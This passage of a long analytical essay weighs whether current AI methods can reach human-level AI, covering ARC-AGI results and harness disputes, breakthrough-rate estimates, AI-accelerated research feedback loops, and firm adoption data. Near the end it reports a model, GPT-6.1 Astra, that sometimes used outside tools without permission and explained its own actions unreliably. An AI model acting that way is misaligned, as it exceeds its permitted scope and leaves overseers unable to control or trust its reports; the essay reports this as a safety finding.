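Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He likens today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours. He also describes asking a model to fix a bug, which it does by introducing a second one. When he complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

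Part of his explanation is that companies tune reinforcement learning to benchmarks. That is plausible, but his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the conversation dates from 2025. When pressed on what the missing principle might be, he said he had opinions he couldn't discuss freely. His one real argument that the principle exists is that people have it.

Other evidence also has problems. The Decoder cites an Apple study in which reasoning models' performance collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could write.

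Recent mathematics is evidence against the view that current methods lack something only a new idea can supply. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. The solution couldn't have been in the training data, because the problem was still open. But the techniques probably were, along with an enormous number of other proofs, and a computer or an expert can check a proof. A new problem can still be similar to those a model has practised, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar.

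### What ARC-AGI was built to test

François Chollet published the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not prepared for. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet intended the puzzles to reward quick learning over stored knowledge, and most people find them fairly easy.

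François Chollet told Patel in 2024 that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI. "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years," he said, because the rush to language models had drawn money and attention away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and added that no language model had come close to succeeding on the ARC benchmark, which was by then no longer true.

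GPT-4o scored about 5% on version 1 in 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76% that December. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, wrote then that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to that score. Anyone who counts reasoning models as a fundamental advance can therefore say that Chollet was right about the methods of early 2024, and that the missing idea arrived within months. Version 2 was harder, but scores on it also rose quickly. Google reported 31% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

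Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, versions 1 and 2 measured "passive" intelligence, while version 3 measures the ability to adapt while acting. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and a model loses marks if it needs more actions on a level than the median person who finished it. People can solve every game, but by OpenAI's estimate the average tester would score only 48% on the public set.

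| Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | Set-ups with more support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% on the public games, against 13.3% there with the official set-up |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | cleared every level with software from Nvidia |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### The dispute over 62.7% and 99.9%

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as ChatGPT does. Sol's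 score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two arrangements. In the standard one, every model has the same simple interface and selects which notes to carry forward. In the other, a model can use the memory features its developer designed for it.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. With the same set-up, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large jump from one model to the next.

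ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard interface, which is also the only fair way to rank companies. But the resulting score may be a poor measure of a model's ability to work out rules, since a person who lost their train of thought after every move would play badly too. Astra scored 96.7% with its memory features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard set-up, so its main difficulty there seems to have been retaining what it had learned. If so, better memory within a task can do some of what critics expect continual learning to do.

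ARC Prize had predicted that models would keep needing more exploration than people even when they solved a game. But with its memory features on and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch announcement, called this efficiency part of a "step change". The result counts against the view that transformers can't learn something new from a little experience. It doesn't contradict Patel, whose estimate concerns the amount of data used to train a model. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar games Astra practised on before the test.

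The scores refute the specific prediction that systems descended from language models would stay stuck on puzzles they hadn't seen before. On version 3, the best result under the standard set-up rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ordinary work often has neither. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model could keep improving at a job for months. Nor can it settle whether present methods were enough, since OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training method and may have used a new one.

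### The case that present methods will do

The simplest argument for present methods is that they keep working. Transformer's article is sympathetic to researchers looking for alternatives, but it concedes that language models with enough data may reach AGI, a loosely defined goal, before any alternative is ready. ARC-AGI fits a wider pattern in which critics name a task that models can't do and a later model does it. This pattern puts the burden on critics to say which remaining gaps won't close in the same way, though it doesn't prove that all of them will.

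Forethought accepts most of the critics' case, including that today's models need far more data than people and transfer skills poorly to new situations. It expects both weaknesses to persist for some time. But it thinks AI systems could match human AI researchers anyway, because they would be faster, more numerous and better read. Those systems could then look for a learning method as efficient as the human one. On this view, current methods could lead to human-level AI indirectly, by producing systems good enough at AI research to find a better method.

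A new learning method invented inside a data centre would probably also work in the outside world, though a common objection is that it would fail there. Forethought answers this objection by distinguishing a trained network from the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning procedure mastered both games. Similarly, developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for sound and images.

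The argument is weaker on how the AI systems would make the discovery. Finding a learning method that human researchers have missed for decades is a clear example of a problem far from the training data, and experiments on it may give little feedback until one succeeds. Even a very efficient learner would need some practice at each job, and companies would have to collect the data for it. Forethought thinks a few months would be enough. Its scenario still needs a fundamental advance, and it disagrees with Sutskever and Tworek mainly about who will make it.

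### What the alternatives have shown so far

LeCun has founded AMI Labs to pursue what he thinks is missing. His design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A system that watches a cup fall would predict that it lands and breaks, without working out the position of each fragment. An agent could use such predictions to compare possible actions before taking one. V-JEPA 2, a version from Meta, let a robot carry out requests to move objects it had never seen before. This is useful, but such planning has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks.

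Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion by the time of his interview and had no product. He thinks the money is enough to test a new idea, since AlexNet needed two graphics chips and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people recognised the transformer's importance only after it had kept working at larger and larger scales. He added that OpenAI alone was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. The evidence on scale-dependent advances supports Patel on this point.

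Tworek has started a laboratory called Core Automation. According to The Decoder, it aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than the transformer. It has not announced any results.

Pathway, another AI company, has published a new idea whose results can be measured. A transformer does more reasoning by writing more text, all of which it must keep in memory. Pathway's BDH-CQ instead stores the state of a problem as a fixed-size set of numbers and passes it repeatedly through the same network to refine the answer, so extra passes take more time but no more memory. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that BDH-CQ solved almost 30% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 150 million parameters. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better at its low setting, at about 11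 times the cost. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, says he replicated BDH-CQ's score.

This is weak evidence for a successor to the transformer. The best conventional models solve nearly all of version 1. BDH-CQ isn't exceptional even among small networks, because in 2025 a Samsung researcher reported about 45% on version 1 with a looping network of only 7 million parameters. Pathway plans a version with 600 billion parameters and a full language model but has shown neither. The result shows that a different design can solve one kind of puzzle efficiently. To show an advantage like the transformer's, Pathway would have to train its design and a transformer at several sizes on the same broad data and find that its design's lead grows with size.

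### Human-level AI and useful AI

People who think human-level AI needs a new idea often agree that AI will become much more useful without one. Patel holds both views. Much office work consists of common tasks. Even if a model learns inefficiently, a company can afford to train it on these tasks because the company can spread the cost over an enormous number of uses. No employer could spend $1 billion training one person, but if a company spends that much teaching a model a skill and customers use the skill a billion times, the training costs $1 per use.

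Most of the other critics also leave room for practical progress with current methods. Chollet accepted in 2024 that language models could become more capable and more valuable to businesses. Sutskever says that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, though it wouldn't transform everything. Marcus comes closest to predicting near-term trouble, because he thinks the case for spending trillions on data centres is crumbling.

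Customers also put up with serious faults. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly led one general ranking in early November. In a test of factual recall and made-up answers, it scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, the best result of any model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). People who use such a system for research have to check its answers, but it can still save them time.

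How much a missing idea would delay useful AI therefore depends on the job. Patel expects the gap to matter in jobs, including software engineering, where people deal every day with problems that nobody could have trained for. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Robotics may already be delayed for this reason. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but robots still cannot handle complex, open-ended tasks on their own, even with millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

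An automated AI researcher is the practical product for which it is hardest to tell whether current methods are enough, because its work would include judging which untested ideas deserve an experiment. Current methods could meet OpenAI's 2028 target, or narrowly miss it, if that judgement improves with enough practice on past experiments. But if it depends on learning from a handful of examples, as people do, developers would need to find a new way for models to learn before they could automate AI research.

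## How often breakthroughs arrive and whether AI can speed them up

If automating AI research needs a new learning method, the delay depends on how soon someone finds one. The frequency of past breakthroughs gives a rough idea of how likely that is in a given period. AI may be changing those odds, because the companies looking for new methods already use it for part of their research.

### A constant-rate estimate

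Lu and colleagues count three breakthroughs in 14 years, a rate of about 0.21 a year. The simplest model assumes that this rate is constant, so a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, however long ago the last one came. If λ is the yearly rate, the chance of exactly k breakthroughs in t years is

P(k) = (λt)ᵏ × e^(−λt) / k!

The chance of at least one breakthrough in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of breakthroughs per year. This is 47% over three years and 66% over five. The chance of two or more in five years is 29%, and the average wait for the next one is 4.7 years.

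With only three events, the true rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.63 breakthroughs a year, which puts the chance of at least one in five years anywhere between 20% and 96%.

### What the count includes

The estimate also depends on who chose the breakthroughs and when. Lu and colleagues chose theirs knowing which methods had succeeded, and their 14-year period begins with AlexNet, so it must include at least one breakthrough. Starting the period just after AlexNet leaves two breakthroughs in almost the same length of time. The table applies the same formula to other reasonable counts.

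| What counts | Number and period | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the transformer, large language models | 3 in 14 years | 66% |
| The same list, starting just after AlexNet | 2 in 14 years | 51% |
| Freethink's four, which include reasoning models | 4 in 14 years | 76% |
| Freethink's four, residual networks and AlphaGo | 6 in 14 years | 88% |
| Lu and colleagues' three and backpropagation (1986) | 4 in 40 years | 39% |

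Even if nothing since the transformer counts as a breakthrough, the nine-year gap is only weak evidence of a slowdown. Counting only AlexNet and the transformer gives two breakthroughs in 14 years, and at that rate a given nine-year stretch has a 28% chance of containing none.

A constant rate is also an assumption. In the standard economic theory of innovation, advances arrive at random at a rate that depends on research spending. Spending on AI has risen enormously, so by that theory breakthroughs should now come faster. Lu and colleagues criticise the theory and expect breakthroughs to come more slowly, because they think each success draws researchers away from the ideas the next one would need. Doubling the rate of 0.21 would raise the five-year chance from 66% to 88%, and halving it would lower the chance to 41%.

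### From discovery to use

A breakthrough doesn't help most users when it first appears. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost five and a half years later. Learning from human preferences took about as long to move from simulated robots to chatbots. Part of the wait was for computing power, since early transformers were far too small to hold a useful conversation.

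Reasoning models reached users much faster because companies could apply the new training to large language models they already had and sell the result to existing customers.

The chance that a new breakthrough reaches a mass audience within ten years depends heavily on the lag between publication and wide use. With a lag like the transformer's, the breakthrough has to arrive in the next 4.6 years, and at the constant rate the chance of that is 63%. With a lag of six months, the chance is 87%. If the longer lag holds, any new method that ordinary people will be using widely by 2031 has probably been published already, and a shortage of breakthroughs that began today would take years to affect most users.

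The lag also casts doubt on the original count. Lu and colleagues list the transformer and large language models as separate breakthroughs, but large language models are largely the transformer put to practical use.

### Advances that look small at first

Some of the lag occurs because an advance whose benefit depends on scale is hard to recognise. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the ratio was about 77 at 2017 compute levels, so someone testing only at the easy level would have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

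An advance could even look like a failure in a small test. Suppose a new architecture needs three times as much compute as the transformer in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did against the LSTM. The two would be about level at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new design would be almost twice as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 11 times as efficient at 10²². One H100 chip running at 40% of full speed can finish the 10¹⁸ FLOP test in about 40 minutes. The 10²² FLOP test would take a thousand such chips seven hours, and few researchers would run it for a design that had just done worse than the transformer.

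Training methods can also fail to help until models are large enough. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have tried both ideas years earlier and found no reason to continue.

### More people and more experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates of what goes into AI research. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute on the final training runs of its models and the rest on experiments. With these resources, a company can test far more unfamiliar ideas than any university can.

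A full-scale test needs more computing power every year. The largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. A company whose computing power grew only as fast as the world's could run about a third fewer frontier-sized experiments each year than the year before. It could run many more small experiments, but those are the most likely to miss an advance that depends on scale.

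Local opposition to data centres could make compute even scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Adding researchers may not help much either if they increasingly work on the same topics, as Lu and colleagues find. The remaining possibility is that AI systems do more of the research.

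### What the companies report

OpenAI's claim to have an automated "research intern" rests on its own measurements, and people still choose what the intern works on. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That is good evidence that its researchers find the models useful, but it measures how much they use the models, not how much they benefit. When it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said the model had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. It did not mention this in the 81-page system card, the safety report it published with the model.

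Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so any bias in Claude's favor would inflate the figure. Even an accurate 26% wouldn't mean research had sped up by a similar amount. If Claude's share took no time and everything else stayed the same, the same work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times.

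Other figures from Anthropic vary widely. Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has said in a system card that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

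METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is the strongest outside evidence that AI is accelerating research. A twofold speed-up is well within the estimate's uncertainty interval, so the estimate conflicts less with the system card than it might seem to.

Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That is a real improvement on individual decisions, but a research project consists of hundreds of them, and a few bad ones early on can waste the work that follows.

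### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Because nobody had published the answers, the agents could not have memorised them or found them online.

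One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to design an alarm that warns users when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for running experiments on graphics chips.

Both papers failed, the first scoring 2 and the second 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own first ideas, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed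 its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, the agent found a better dataset but again produced no new contribution, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

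Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. A software fault wiped the agents' working memory 19 times across the two main runs. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, although the agents didn't use all of theirs.

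The experiment is also dated. It predates GPT-6 Astra, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest models. It is still better evidence about open-ended research than a conference acceptance would be. In repeats of the NeurIPS review process, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

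### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If better AI makes research faster, faster research produces better AI, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

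They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of software progress by the growth of research effort. They take both to triple each year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the last term they use 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For a one-point gain to lead to another full point, the better model therefore has to raise research effort by about 1 / 6.5, or 15%.

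To see how close AI is to this threshold, they take the fourfold productivity gain from the Anthropic survey and assume there was no gain in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released that month, so the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. METR's survey figures would give only 2–4%. AI would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

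A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, one point of improvement from another source adds about 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of more than twice the original gain. That could offset a good part of a slowdown in human ideas without causing an explosion.

The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 17% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop appears to be getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

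Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay asking where the "intelligence explosion" was, he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The gains OpenAI reported in November count against that interpretation, but finishing an assigned task in a few hours is very different from deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Even if he is right, progress won't necessarily speed up. AI systems could take over all the research, and progress could still slow if ideas became harder to find faster than the systems got better at research.

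### Training compute as the bottleneck

Ho argues in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that models of this loop overestimate how much research effort contributes to software progress. If much of past progress came from applying a few old advances at ever larger scale, AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would not get those gains. Replacing every human researcher with a thousand AI ones wouldn't help unless they found new methods that worked without larger training runs.

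Forethought expects an explosion despite shortages of data, but it accepts that this objection could "very plausibly block" one. If software progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the return to research is also half as large. Ho also thinks many estimates err in the other direction by assuming that software progress is threefold a year. He thinks tenfold is closer, which would make the return higher.

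The table applies the two corrections to Cunningham and colleagues' formula, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year. It shows how much each point of capability would have to add to research effort.

| Software progress | None of it depends on growing compute | Half of it depends on growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15% | 31% |
| 10× a year | 7% | 15% |

The 9% estimate is above the threshold in one case and below it in the other three. Whether the loop is already self-sustaining depends on two numbers that nobody outside the companies knows. The case that favours acceleration is the least reliable, because it combines a high estimate of software progress with a survey figure that is probably inflated. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding models suggests research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year.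 That would lower the return and raise all four thresholds.

Ho sees ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers might find an architecture that scales much better, or many refinements that work at any size. They might also improve training data or build better practice environments, which may depend less on the size of training runs. He suspects the first two are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. He leans against extreme acceleration but sees roughly a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a single year.

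### Refinements so far

Nearly all of AI's published successes in AI research are refinements. Kirgis and colleagues list evaluations in which agents sped up the training of a small language model beyond a human baseline, used weaker models to train stronger ones, or searched for more efficient programs. In each case the agent had a fixed score to improve and could check thousands of attempts automatically. None of these results is a fundamental advance. The redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic could describe one.

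Refinements of this kind can produce a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one ten times cheaper reduces the total by 45%, and making it free reduces the total by 50%. Further progress then depends on the part AI can't improve. They expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as with making code faster, and least with architectures, where a proper test takes a large training run.

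The agents in the two case studies would have been poorly suited to finding the next transformer. They tried their most ambitious ideas first and dropped them after small, weak tests. A researcher who worked this way would miss an advance that shows its value only at scale. Companies could also avoid promising new techniques because they would have to pay to teach their AI systems to use them, a cost Forethought calls the "paradigm tax".

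Forethought still expects AI to invent techniques as important as the transformer once it can match human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also think that narrow progress could lead to broader advances, for instance if an agent trying to raise a benchmark score came across a much more efficient way to learn. AI agents could also explore neglected ideas, such as unpopular architectures, because they have no careers to risk.

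Even if AI has no original ideas, it could speed up the next breakthrough by doing the engineering. Suppose that implementing and debugging ideas takes a third of the time needed to find a breakthrough, and that thinking and large experiments take the rest. If AI made the engineering instantaneous, breakthroughs would arrive 1.5 times as often, and the chance of one within five years would rise from 66% to 80%. To raise it much further, AI would have to get better at choosing which ideas to test, or companies would have to give it far more compute for testing.

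## Whether the slower step is putting AI to use

People get little from new methods until someone builds them into products and organisations learn to use those products. If this is the slower step, a shortage of fundamental advances could hold back capability for years without delaying practical use much.

### Discovery and implementation

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former president of Google China, made an early version of this case in *The Four Waves of A.I.* (Lee, 2018). He argued that deep learning and plentiful data had lifted AI to a new plateau, and that companies would now look for profitable ways to use it. He compared this to the period when people learned to light rooms, cook and run trains with electricity. According to Fortune (2018), his book distinguishes an Age of Discovery, when brilliant researchers have the advantage, from an Age of Implementation. Lee thought AI had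 seen only one true breakthrough in 60 years and would need dozens more to reach general intelligence, but he expected narrow AI to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Later events didn't test this cleanly, because discovery continued. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes an NBER survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that the most common use of AI was generating text with language models, at 41% of firms. About 30% used machine learning to process data, which is closer to what Lee had in mind. Firms kept applying the older methods, but the most common use today depends on an advance that his account left out.

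In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into three stages: invention (new methods and capabilities, such as language models), innovation (products, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion, in which people first try the products and later adapt their work to them. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. According to a summary by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, they argue that the speed of adoption determines the speed of technological change, and that economic, social and infrastructure factors limit how fast adoption happens.

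On both accounts, AI use can grow for years with existing methods. But the pace of adoption also depends partly on the models, since a better one may need less supervision or staff training.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in any business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% had between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' plans implied 22% within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% up to early May. By July it was about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, so the plans were roughly accurate. Firms' plans were also accurate in early 2025, when about 9% planned to use AI within six months and adoption matched that by the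 end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

The best models improved a great deal over those months, but adoption rose only about as fast as firms had planned. This suggests that most firms were not waiting for a better model. If adoption kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. That date is only a rough guide, because adoption of a new technology often speeds up partway.

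Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put employment-weighted AI use at 11%, down by a percentage point. It used Census results released on 20 November 2025, which were still based on an older question about AI "in producing goods and services". The broader question that the bureau introduced that month gives an employment-weighted figure of 32%. Mint also cited other evidence of a stall, including a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that growth in a different survey of individuals was strongest in the quarter ending in November 2025, which suggests that any stall was brief.

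Surveys also disagree because they ask different people.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US employers of all sizes | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals in the US, about generative AI at work | 41% |
| NBER, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives of about 6,000 firms in four countries | 69% |
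| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of its US small-business programme | 86% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people at organisations worldwide | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the most representative of American firms, most of which are small. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* charts Census data up to 9 August by firm size, showing that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI. In McKinsey's sample, by contrast, 36% of respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

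### From adoption to results

Many firms that use AI use it lightly. ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 18% of the businesses using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. Executives in the NBER survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found adoption deepening at large companies without a matching rise in profit. Among organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps of work) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. About the same share of respondents as a year earlier, 37%, credited AI with any positive effect on operating profit. That share would not rise if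 existing effects had only grown larger, but the share reporting a significant effect worth at least 5% of profit also stayed at about 6%.

Individuals are more positive than firms about AI's effect on productivity. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but 89% of the firms in the NBER survey reported no effect over the previous three years. Executives at those firms expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

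One explanation is that firms have added AI to old routines. Nearly three-quarters of the 6% with large profit effects had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, against a quarter of the others. However, McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and firms that were already doing well with AI may have had more reason to reorganise. One in five respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey in which 47% of small-business workers cited privacy or security as a barrier, 41% did not see how AI applied to their business, and 41% cited a lack of skills. Training could remove the last two barriers without any advance in machine learning, but only about one in ten workers had been offered training.

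Better evidence comes from software, where researchers can count output instead of asking for opinions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their subsequent output. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

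| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gains shrink toward the end of the process because people still review the changes and decide what to release. Demirer and his co-authors estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, that elasticity gives

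output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI supplies, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up. If this is how most work behaves, faster growth in capability adds little to use until AI takes over the human stages as well.

More releases haven't yet led to more use, either. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves. This is a serious omission, because 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could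 build it with coding agents.

### Reliability

Human review takes up so much of the process partly because AI still makes mistakes. METR's results from spring 2026 show how much the standard of success matters. At a 50% success rate the time horizon was at least 16 hours, but at 80% it was only about three. The curve behind these horizons is logistic:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is three hours, β is about 0.83. On that curve, a model would reach 95% success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of under four minutes. These two figures extend the curve well beyond what METR can measure reliably, and a few faulty test tasks could make the 99% figure much too low. But they help explain why a model that can do two days'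 work in a test may still not be trusted with an hour of unattended bookkeeping.

If horizons keep doubling every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in about mid-2028, after seven doublings. If a research slowdown stretched the doubling time to eight months, reaching eight hours would take until late 2030. For work that nobody checks, slower research could therefore delay the use of AI by more than two years, even if organisations were ready.

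Plenty of work doesn't need that standard. A tool that fails one time in five is still useful for drafting a report that somebody will read anyway. Companies can also make an unreliable model safer to use by adding automatic tests or requiring a person's approval before risky steps. These measures take time and money but require no new research.

More capability doesn't automatically make an agent reliable, so some of the remaining barriers to using AI may need better training methods as well as time. One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done. It also sometimes used outside tools without permission when this could be unsafe. Saachi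 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

### Models held back on purpose

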